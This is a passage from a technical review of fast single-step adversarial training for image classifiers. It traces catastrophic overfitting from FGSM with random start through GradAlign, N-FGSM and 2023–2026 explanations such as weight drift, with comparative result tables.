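2. $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\bigr)$. The program computes one gradient at the shifted image and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. $\delta \leftarrow \max(\min(\delta,\varepsilon),-\varepsilon)$. This clips the perturbation to the budget, as in PGD.
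4. $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. A second backward pass updates the weights, where τ is the learning rate.

"Fast is better than free" set ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and recommended a step α of 10/255. If a pixel value of 100 has an upward gradient and a random shift of −6, the step changes the shift to +4 and the network trains on a value of 104. If the random shift is +3, the step changes it to +13, which clipping reduces to +8. Averaged over all random starts, 62.5% of pixel values finish at the limit, and the others finish between 2 and 8 away from the original.

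Wong and colleagues trained a network for 30 epochs with each of several starts and step sizes, which took about 12 minutes each time. They tested them with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts:

| Start | Step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
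| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

As expected, starting from any nonzero perturbation kept training from failing, but only with a moderate step size. A step of 16/255 always moves a pixel value to the perturbation limit, wherever it started, and the resulting network had no robustness.

Wong and colleagues describe random-start FGSM training as being as effective as PGD training. This is true when compared with the result published by Mądry and colleagues, 45.8% accuracy under PGD attack. But when Wong and colleagues ran seven-step PGD training with their own network and learning-rate schedule, it took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%, 4.6 points more than their best single-step result.

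Tramèr and colleagues had trained on a similar attack without much success, using half the perturbation budget for a random step of fixed size and half for the gradient step. When Wong and colleagues repeated this on MNIST with ten random seeds, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. Drawing the random starting perturbation uniformly from the whole budget raised the average to 72.9%. Also making the gradient step as large as the whole budget raised it to 86.2% and reduced the standard deviation to less than one point.

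Single-step training had produced gradient masking before, so a good score under PGD was not conclusive evidence of robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and calculated their exact robustness with an integer-programming solver, which doesn't rely on gradients to find adversarial examples. At ε = 0.1, the single-step network classified 96.8% of digits correctly under every permitted perturbation, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on 40-step PGD. The calculation was too large to finish at ε = 0.3 or for networks trained on bigger datasets.

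On ImageNet, they compared their method with free training:

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Random-start FGSM | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, $m$ = 4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Random-start FGSM | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, $m$ = 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Robustness was similar, but the faster method lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy.

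### Where the speed came from

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, when earlier methods had taken 10 to 80 hours. Much of the speedup came from two techniques they borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, rather than from the attack. One was a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back, so that training needs far fewer epochs. The other was mixed-precision arithmetic, which does most calculations with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

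They also applied both techniques to the older methods and measured how long each took to reach 45% under PGD. All the times below come from the same hardware, and the epochs for free training include replays:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step, original version | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original version | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Seven-step, with both techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
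| Free, with both techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Random-start FGSM, with both techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Training became 783 times as fast from the first row to the last. Seven-step training became 284 times as fast without any change to the attack. A factor of about 20 came from needing fewer epochs, and a factor of 14 came from faster epochs. The original version also used a different network, so low precision doesn't explain all of the speedup per epoch. Replacing seven steps with a single step made each epoch about four times as fast, in line with the gradient counts, but the single-step network needed 15 epochs to reach the target instead of 10, so the change made training 2.8 times as fast overall.

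The split is different on ImageNet. Mixed precision shortened random-start training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours and free training from 52.2 to 38.8. Most of the remaining difference between the two methods comes from the number of gradients. Random-start FGSM used 30 per image (two in each of 15 epochs), while free training needed 92. When Wong and colleagues gave free training their own schedule and the same amount of computation at 4/255, its accuracy under PGD was 27.8%, compared with 30.2% for random-start FGSM, but they had not tuned the schedule for free training.

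### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called the failure in these two runs catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, where an ordinarily overfitted network does well. The network has overfitted to the FGSM attack and no longer resists stronger ones. Wong and colleagues saw this happen when perturbations started at zero and when the step size exceeded 11/255, and they found that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs made it more likely. They thought it might explain why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

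*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a typical case, a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM for 30 epochs at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, FGSM was nearly as damaging as PGD. The network classified 43.5% of test images correctly under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD, and the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy jumped to 86.7% under FGSM and fell to zero under PGD. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar run, in which robustness peaked at epoch 15 and the collapse began at about epoch 23.

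The collapse can't be detected from training loss and clean accuracy alone. The loss falls because the network now classifies FGSM examples easily, and clean accuracy is also high. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, collapsed networks ended at 85.2% clean accuracy, compared with 81.9% for networks trained on ten-step examples.

Wong and colleagues found that they could detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy under this attack drops suddenly, training stops and the earlier weights are kept. With this early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%, probably because training ended while the learning rate was still high. Another remedy was to switch to multi-step PGD when the collapse begins and return to FGSM once the network recovers. *Understanding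 Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) objects that this adds computation and does not explain why the multi-step examples help.

### Why a random start only delays the collapse

Wong and colleagues believed that random starts work by making the adversarial examples more varied. FGSM from a zero start moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network may learn to resist only perturbations at the limit. As evidence, they found that successful PGD perturbations lay further inside the budget for a collapsed network than for a robust one.

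Free training already counts against this explanation. It starts from zero and moves in steps of ε, so its perturbations contain only the values −ε, 0 and ε, yet its networks were robust to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation directly using ten-step training with ε = 8/255. They moved every value of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε, so the network never trained on values in between. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal ten-step training.

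They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Some pixel values start on the wrong side and don't reach the limit. For a step α of at most 2ε, the mean squared change per pixel value is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{d} = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. With α = 2ε it is exactly ε, the same as for plain FGSM, and that is the step size at which random-start training collapsed in the table above. Length matters because FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss, whose error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

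If this is right, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a step of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

The random start shortens the perturbation by 11%, which can't help much as the budget keeps growing. In experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and adding the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start networks had no robustness. Early stopping recovered 22.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, well below the 30.7% from ten-step training.

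### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. After that, the gradient at the clean image was almost unrelated to the gradient a few steps away, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer pointed in similar directions.

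This can happen in a very small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. A small random change to the image could then switch many of the ReLU units after this filter on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

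They also proved that a wide network of this simple kind has an alignment of at least 0.5 when its weights are still random. The deep CIFAR-10 network started at 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first and fails only later.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM loss when the gradients disagree:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y) + \lambda\bigl(1-\cos(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

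Here η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the gradient is (3, 1) at the image and (2, 1) at the nearby point, the cosine is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.01λ. If the second gradient is (−1, 3), the two are perpendicular and the penalty is λ. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so a network can't reduce it by shrinking its gradients.

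The penalty contains gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a backward pass. This made training take about three times as long as with FGSM. Five-step training would take about the same time, judging by the number of gradients computed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the methods on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. Each network faced 50-step PGD with 10 restarts at the budget used in its training, and the figures are averages over five runs:

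| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Free, $m$ = 8 | 77.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Two-step with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

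At a perturbation size of 8/255, there is little reason to use GradAlign, because two-step training was about as robust with roughly half the computation. At 16/255, GradAlign was the only single-step method that worked. Two-step training collapsed in some runs and not in others, so its average robust accuracy of 9.9% has a standard deviation of 14 points. The robustness tests used only 1,000 images, so differences of about a point between methods mean little.

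AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. GradAlign also prevented the collapse on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but was further behind ten-step training there, with 42.1% against 52.1% at 8/255.

### The distorted decision boundary

FGSM training uses only the end point of each perturbation. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that a collapsed network may classify the original image and its FGSM example correctly but misclassify some of the images between them. A weaker version of the attack then succeeds where the full version fails. They called this decision boundary distortion. FGSM misses these images because it always takes the full step, while PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at one of them.

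To measure distortion, they took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the path between the two versions of each image. Distortion is the share of these images for which the network misclassifies at least one point. If the network classifies 400 images correctly at both ends and misclassifies 300 of them somewhere in between, distortion is 0.75.

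Kim and colleagues tracked distortion through 200 epochs of random-start FGSM training at 8/255. Distortion began to rise at epoch 22, just as accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. It disappeared from epoch 45 to epoch 72 and the network regained its robustness, but the network then collapsed again and never recovered. Two multi-step methods showed no distortion at any point. So even at the standard budget, a random start may not protect a network that trains for much longer than the 30 epochs Wong and colleagues used.

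The loss also becomes highly curved where the boundary is distorted, which is consistent with the drop in gradient alignment. Kim and colleagues suggested that GradAlign works because it keeps the loss nearly linear, which makes vulnerable stretches less likely. Neither measurement shows which change comes first.

They concluded that the problem comes from the perturbation's fixed length, not its direction. Their method therefore computes a random-start FGSM perturbation and divides it into $c$ equal parts. It runs a forward pass at the end of each part and trains on the first point that the network gets wrong, or on the end point if there is none. For example, if $c$ = 4 and the network fails at one half and three quarters of the way, the method trains on the point at one half. The extra forward passes take time but need no further gradients.

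This prevented the collapse at a budget of 8/255, and accuracy on the training images under seven-step PGD came close to 100%, as in multi-step training. Results at larger budgets were mixed. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that the method could benefit from a larger training budget but was less robust than the paper's own method. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues tuned the method separately for each budget and dataset, but it still collapsed in some settings.

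Some images also seem more likely to cause collapse than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 images grouped by gradient size. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. This is further evidence against using one step size for every image.

### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues objected to how earlier methods treated the random start. If the noise is part of the attack, the final perturbation has to stay within the budget, and clipping can undo much of the gradient step. They treated the noise as a change to the training image that comes before the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, draws η uniformly between −2ε and 2ε and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

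$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\bigr)$$

N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbation back to the budget, so with ε = 8/255 a pixel value can end up as much as 24 away from its original. If its noise is +12 and the gradient points upwards, it finishes at +20. Clipping would reduce that to +8, but it would also reduce the noise alone to +8, so the gradient would have no effect on that value. With noise this large, clipping would remove the gradient's effect on a quarter of all pixel values. N-FGSM always keeps the whole gradient step, and it takes no more computation than plain FGSM.

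In CIFAR-10 experiments with a perturbation budget of 8/255, random-start FGSM reached 46.1% accuracy against PGD attacks and GradAlign reached 48.1%. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's accuracy with a third of the computation, including at larger perturbation budgets, and did not collapse. At 10/255, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that random-start FGSM fails completely, N-FGSM had an accuracy of 41.6%.

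Both the noise and the gradient step affect whether training collapses. Without noise, training collapsed even when de Jorge and colleagues increased the gradient step. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy at 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε reduced it to zero. Noise of up to 2ε worked in most of their experiments, but a wider network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 needed 4ε, and some SVHN runs needed other settings. GradAlign needed a new penalty weight for every budget.

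Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, came to a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first found that aligning logits instead of gradients worked better and took half the training time. Then they removed the alignment and kept only the noise on the image, which still prevented the collapse.

On ImageNet, N-FGSM did only slightly better than FGSM with a random start, reaching 26.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 compared with 25.1%. Studies disagree about which of the two older methods collapses there. At 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM training collapse to 0.1% while the random start reached 16.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen the reverse, with 20.6% for plain FGSM and 0.1% for the random start. They had not repeated their runs with different random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain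 part of the disagreement.

Ten-step training still produced more robust networks than N-FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN at similar clean accuracy, and its lead grew with the perturbation budget. But it requires 11 gradients per image, compared with two for N-FGSM.

The success of N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. N-FGSM typically changes each pixel value by about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM and 0.89ε for the random start, yet of the three, only N-FGSM avoids the collapse at large budgets. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM's loss surface stayed about as smooth as GradAlign's. They cited older theory in which training with noise penalizes abrupt changes in a network's output, but they did not prove that this effect prevents the collapse.

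## What causes the collapse and how much robustness remains (2023 to 2026)

By 2022, extra noise prevented catastrophic overfitting in most CIFAR-10 experiments, but nobody had a settled explanation for the collapse. Newer papers propose at least four explanations, each starting from something that changes in a network around the time it loses its robustness. So much changes at once that comparing the network before and after the collapse can't separate causes from symptoms. It is more informative to know which change came first, and whether the network stays robust when training blocks that change.

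### Attacks that lower the loss

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024), Lin, Yu and Liu found that an attack's perturbation, which is meant to raise the loss, sometimes lowers it. They call the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples. The one-pixel image used earlier to explain gradient masking is an example.

Lin, Yu and Liu counted these abnormal examples during training and found that their number correlated closely with the collapse. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. These examples already exist shortly before the collapse, when the boundary is only slightly distorted. The proposed remedy is a penalty based on how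 many abnormal examples a batch contains and how much the network's outputs change on them.

The order of events suggests that abnormal examples do not start the collapse. *SORA* tracks several warning signs through a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10. The gradients before and after the attack step began to diverge at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD at about batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the gradients did. This fits a loss surface that bends first and then produces abnormal examples, which may still speed up the collapse.

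The penalty also failed on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, where a network trained with it had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The training used the best settings reported for other data, so the penalty may have failed to suppress the abnormal examples on PathMNIST.

### Forgotten features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at which features a network uses to recognise each class. Some belong to a single class and others are shared, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they recorded how much every feature in the last layer contributes to that class's logit, averaged over attacked test images. If two classes have similar lists of contributions, the network relies on the same features for both. They summed these similarities into one score:

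$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0)$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the lists for classes $i$ and $j$. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so the score can't exceed 90.

In multi-step training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 when the network was most robust to 9.0 at the end of training. Robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% over the same period, a gradual decline called robust overfitting. In single-step training, the score fell to 2.1 after the collapse, an average similarity of about 0.02 per pair.

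Wei and colleagues argue that a wheel in a picture of a car also raises the logit for "truck", which is the wrong class. Once the training loss is low, a network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels, even though wheels help rule out the eight classes other than car and truck. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with three classes. Above a certain perturbation budget, training sets the weight on features shared between classes to zero, although a positive weight would make the classifier more robust.

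This explains the gradual decline better than the sudden collapse. In multi-step training, the score fell by almost two thirds and robust accuracy by only five points, so a network can lose most of its shared features and still be robust. The theorem also assumes that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation, but a single-step attack stops doing this when training collapses. Wei and colleagues report the score at only three points of the single-step run (epoch 10, the most robust checkpoint, and after the collapse), so we can't tell whether the shared features disappeared before the robustness or along with it.

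### Shortcuts and backdoors

According to another group of explanations, a collapsed network has learned a separate way of handling FGSM examples. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), Lin, Yu and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of one layer at a time and measured the effect on the loss. Earlier layers were more prone to distortion during the collapse. They concluded that the network had come to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust. To prevent these shortcuts from forming, they perturb the weights during training, by different amounts in different layers.

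Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the shortcut to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern called a trigger to some training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained network then behaves normally except on images that contain the trigger. Zhao and colleagues think FGSM perturbations become weak triggers for the true label. This resembles label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues described ten years earlier.

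Zhao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random-start FGSM at 16/255 and compared the perturbations for different classes. At epoch 5, when the network was robust, each class had its own distribution of perturbations. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the measured distance between these distributions was zero. They infer that a second pathway now determined the gradients, since gradients that depended on image content should still differ between classes.

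Zhao and colleagues argue that the perturbations, though they look alike for every class, still contain a faint class-specific pattern that could trigger the class label. To test this, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class. The collapse no longer occurred. The random-start network finished with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.3% on clean images, compared with 0% and 80.8% without the term.

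That result doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the same term also makes the perturbations more varied, which might help whether or not they contain a trigger. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for images of the same class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. This fits poorly with the theory, since a common trigger should make them more alike. They suggest that PGD's perturbations are more alike because its extra steps find more meaningful directions.

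They also found that collapsed networks contain outliers, weights much larger or smaller than is typical for their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs robust, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers was unreliable. The success of the outlier penalty is better evidence that outliers contribute to the collapse than a before-and-after comparison would be. But noise, gradient alignment and shorter steps can also prevent the collapse, and these methods can't all work by removing a single cause.

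Defences against backdoors also helped. After a collapse, one epoch of ordinary training on clean images could restore a network enough for single-step training to work again. All three runs treated this way finished with some robustness, 15.1% on average under AutoAttack. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. If so, training on clean images removes the shortcut but doesn't stop later training from creating it again.

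### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse at much shorter intervals than an epoch. The experiment used plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. Every 100 batches, the program saved the current weights $w$ and also an exponential moving average $\bar w$, which it updated after each batch:

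$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

The averaged weights follow the current ones slowly. At any moment, the most recent 100 batches contribute only 4.9% of the average.

The collapse happened within 100 batches, between two consecutive checkpoints. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed in a direction close to PGD's. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

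Pan then measured what happens between the two sets of weights. The points on the straight line that joins them are

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w)$$

with the averaged weights at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. At each point, the program computed new attacks and measured the training loss and the robustness. It did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. Along the six later paths, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with the sharpest change beginning at an α of 0.6 to 0.8. Yet the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed end.

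A weight update follows the slope of the training loss. If the loss is almost flat in some direction, training hardly corrects movement that way, and random differences between batches can carry the weights a long distance. Pan calls a direction blind if moving along it barely affects the training loss but destroys robustness. On this account, the weights drift from a robust solution to a fragile one with about the same training loss.

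The flatness may be partly due to the loss function. These runs used strong label smoothing, which lowers the target for the true class from 100%. At the setting of 0.4, under the usual definition, the target is 64% for the true class and 4% for each of the others. Matching that target perfectly still gives a loss of 1.44, while assigning 10% to every class gives 2.30. If the loss was around 1.9, a change of 7.5% would cover about a sixth of the range between those two losses, so a seemingly small percentage change could be a noticeable improvement or deterioration.

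Wei and colleagues prove that label smoothing helps their linear classifier keep shared features, but it did not prevent the networks in these runs from collapsing.

### How large logits stall a weak attack

Pan sketches one way in which a direction could be flat for training and still harm robustness. Suppose the last layer's weights change so that the logit of the correct class moves further ahead of the others. The predictions on clean images stay the same. But the gradient that an attack needs becomes very small. With two classes and a margin of $m$ between their logits, the loss changes with the margin at a rate of

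$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

| Margin | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

The attack starts on a plateau where the loss is close to zero in every direction. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, not its size, but the values here are so small that rounding errors can change their signs or turn them into zeros. An attack with few steps may then stall on the plateau, while a longer one can still leave it and reach the decision boundary.

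Weak attacks did stall on the collapsed network. Accuracy under a three-step attack with a step size of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed. Anyone who evaluated the network with only the three-step attack would have concluded that robustness had almost doubled. FGSM had also become nearly harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

It is less certain that large logits caused this. With the label smoothing in these runs, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds the others by about 2.8, and a larger margin raises it. Training would therefore tend to reduce very large logits rather than leave them unchanged. Pan also reports small margins shortly before the collapse, with medians of 1.02 for the validation images that lost their robustness early and 1.62 for the rest. Pan describes the argument as a sketch, and it explains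 how a blind direction can exist more convincingly than it explains the one these networks took.

### What the drift explains

A network can lose its robustness only through a change in its weights, so finding that the weights moved doesn't by itself explain the collapse. The flat path is a plausible reason why training doesn't move them back, but it doesn't explain why they first moved in that direction.

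Random drift can't fully explain the collapse in plain FGSM training. Pan's argument for averaging assumes that the weights drift in no preferred direction. According to the paper, this assumption fails for plain FGSM, where a persistent bias also shifts the average. The flat path and the detailed timeline both come from plain FGSM runs, so something in those runs was pushing the weights towards the fragile solution, perhaps small decreases in the loss that add up over many batches.

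In the averaging argument, Pan states that the drift of the current weights grows with the number of steps $T$ while the drift of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. These claims can't both hold for the same simple process. If the weights take a random walk, their squared distance from the start grows in proportion to $T$, and so does that of their average, though it is about a third as large. If the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, their average settles, but the weights don't drift away.

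The slow update is enough to explain why the averaged weights survived the first few hundred batches, but it doesn't explain the longer records from other methods. In four of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights lost their robustness 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, they didn't lose it within 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs that could be compared from the records.

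Over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy dropped, the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32. Measuring only once per epoch misses this decline and makes the collapse look more abrupt than it is. In *SORA*, the gradients also changed before robust accuracy did. About 16% of the initially robust validation images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image, and images with small margins tended to lose it first. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order.

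Pan also tried to find which weights were responsible. The eight groups of weights that had changed most accounted for 58% of the total squared change, and all were in the later part of the network. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* found more distortion in earlier layers, but the two studies measured different things, and a small change in an early layer can affect the loss more than a large change in a late one. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the groups to their earlier values raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was not confined to a few layers that a repair could target.

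### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current ones collapse, training can continue from the average. Pan's method does this with a simple rule:

1. After every epoch, run ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images and record the accuracy.
2. Compare it with the best accuracy so far.
3. If it is more than 8 percentage points lower, replace the current weights with the averaged ones and carry on.
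4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five in total.

The choice of reset threshold can greatly affect final accuracy. During 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average already included some of the damage, and the run ended at 7.9%.

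The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM training, where it reached 38.3%, about the same as using the averaged weights at the end. Pan therefore combined it with a stronger single-step method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. This method needs three forward passes per batch. Without the reset, it collapsed in two of four runs and averaged 29.1% under AutoAttack across all four, compared with 50.45% across four runs with the reset.

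Those averages overstate what the reset achieved, because only one of the four protected runs triggered it. Another used a seed that had collapsed without protection, but it stayed robust without a reset. Pan notes elsewhere that adding measurements to a run can change the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. The unprotected run with that seed had also kept high accuracy on the validation images while failing on the test images, so its collapse would probably not have triggered the reset.

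The evidence for the reset therefore comes mainly from one seed, but for that seed it is good. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without looking at the validation accuracy, rescued the run almost as well, with a final accuracy of 49.99%. Returning to the original training loss without resetting the weights did not rescue it. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

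### Choosing the step from the curvature

While the reset repairs a collapse, another approach tries to keep the attack from failing. *SORA* describes a pattern much like the distorted boundary that Kim and colleagues describe, and calls it epsilon overfitting. In a collapsed network trained on FGSM at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which suggests that a fixed step lets the network learn where the perturbed inputs will be.

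*SORA* adjusts the step size using second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes from one point to another. Calculating this directly would be slow, so the method compares two gradients that require little extra computation: the gradient $g$ used by the attack and the gradient $g'$ at the finished adversarial example, which is computed during the weight update. The ratio $v = p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$, where $p$ contains the signs of $g$, equals 1 if the gradient has not changed. The largest step for the next batch is $0.02/(1-v)$, up to a maximum of 16/255, with $v$ averaged over recent batches. This gives about 10/255 at $v = 0.5$ and 5/255 at $v = 0$. Each pixel value then gets a random step between zero and that limit. On PathMNIST, the network reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 1.9% and 74.9% for N-FGSM. On 100 classes of ImageNet,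 the lead under AutoAttack was smaller, at 18.6% against 15.5%.

Removing the adaptive limit on PathMNIST reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, so overshooting seems to contribute to the failure on those images. On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so the curvature hardly affected the steps. The method's success there must therefore come from its other settings and the random variation in the steps.

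### Comparing methods under the same conditions

Most papers in this field test their own method with their own choice of network and training schedule. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained every network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and label smoothing, and without extra data. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each network, they kept the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, and they averaged the results over three random seeds.

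The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET is designed to keep label information out of the attack. PGD-AT is multi-step adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
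| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

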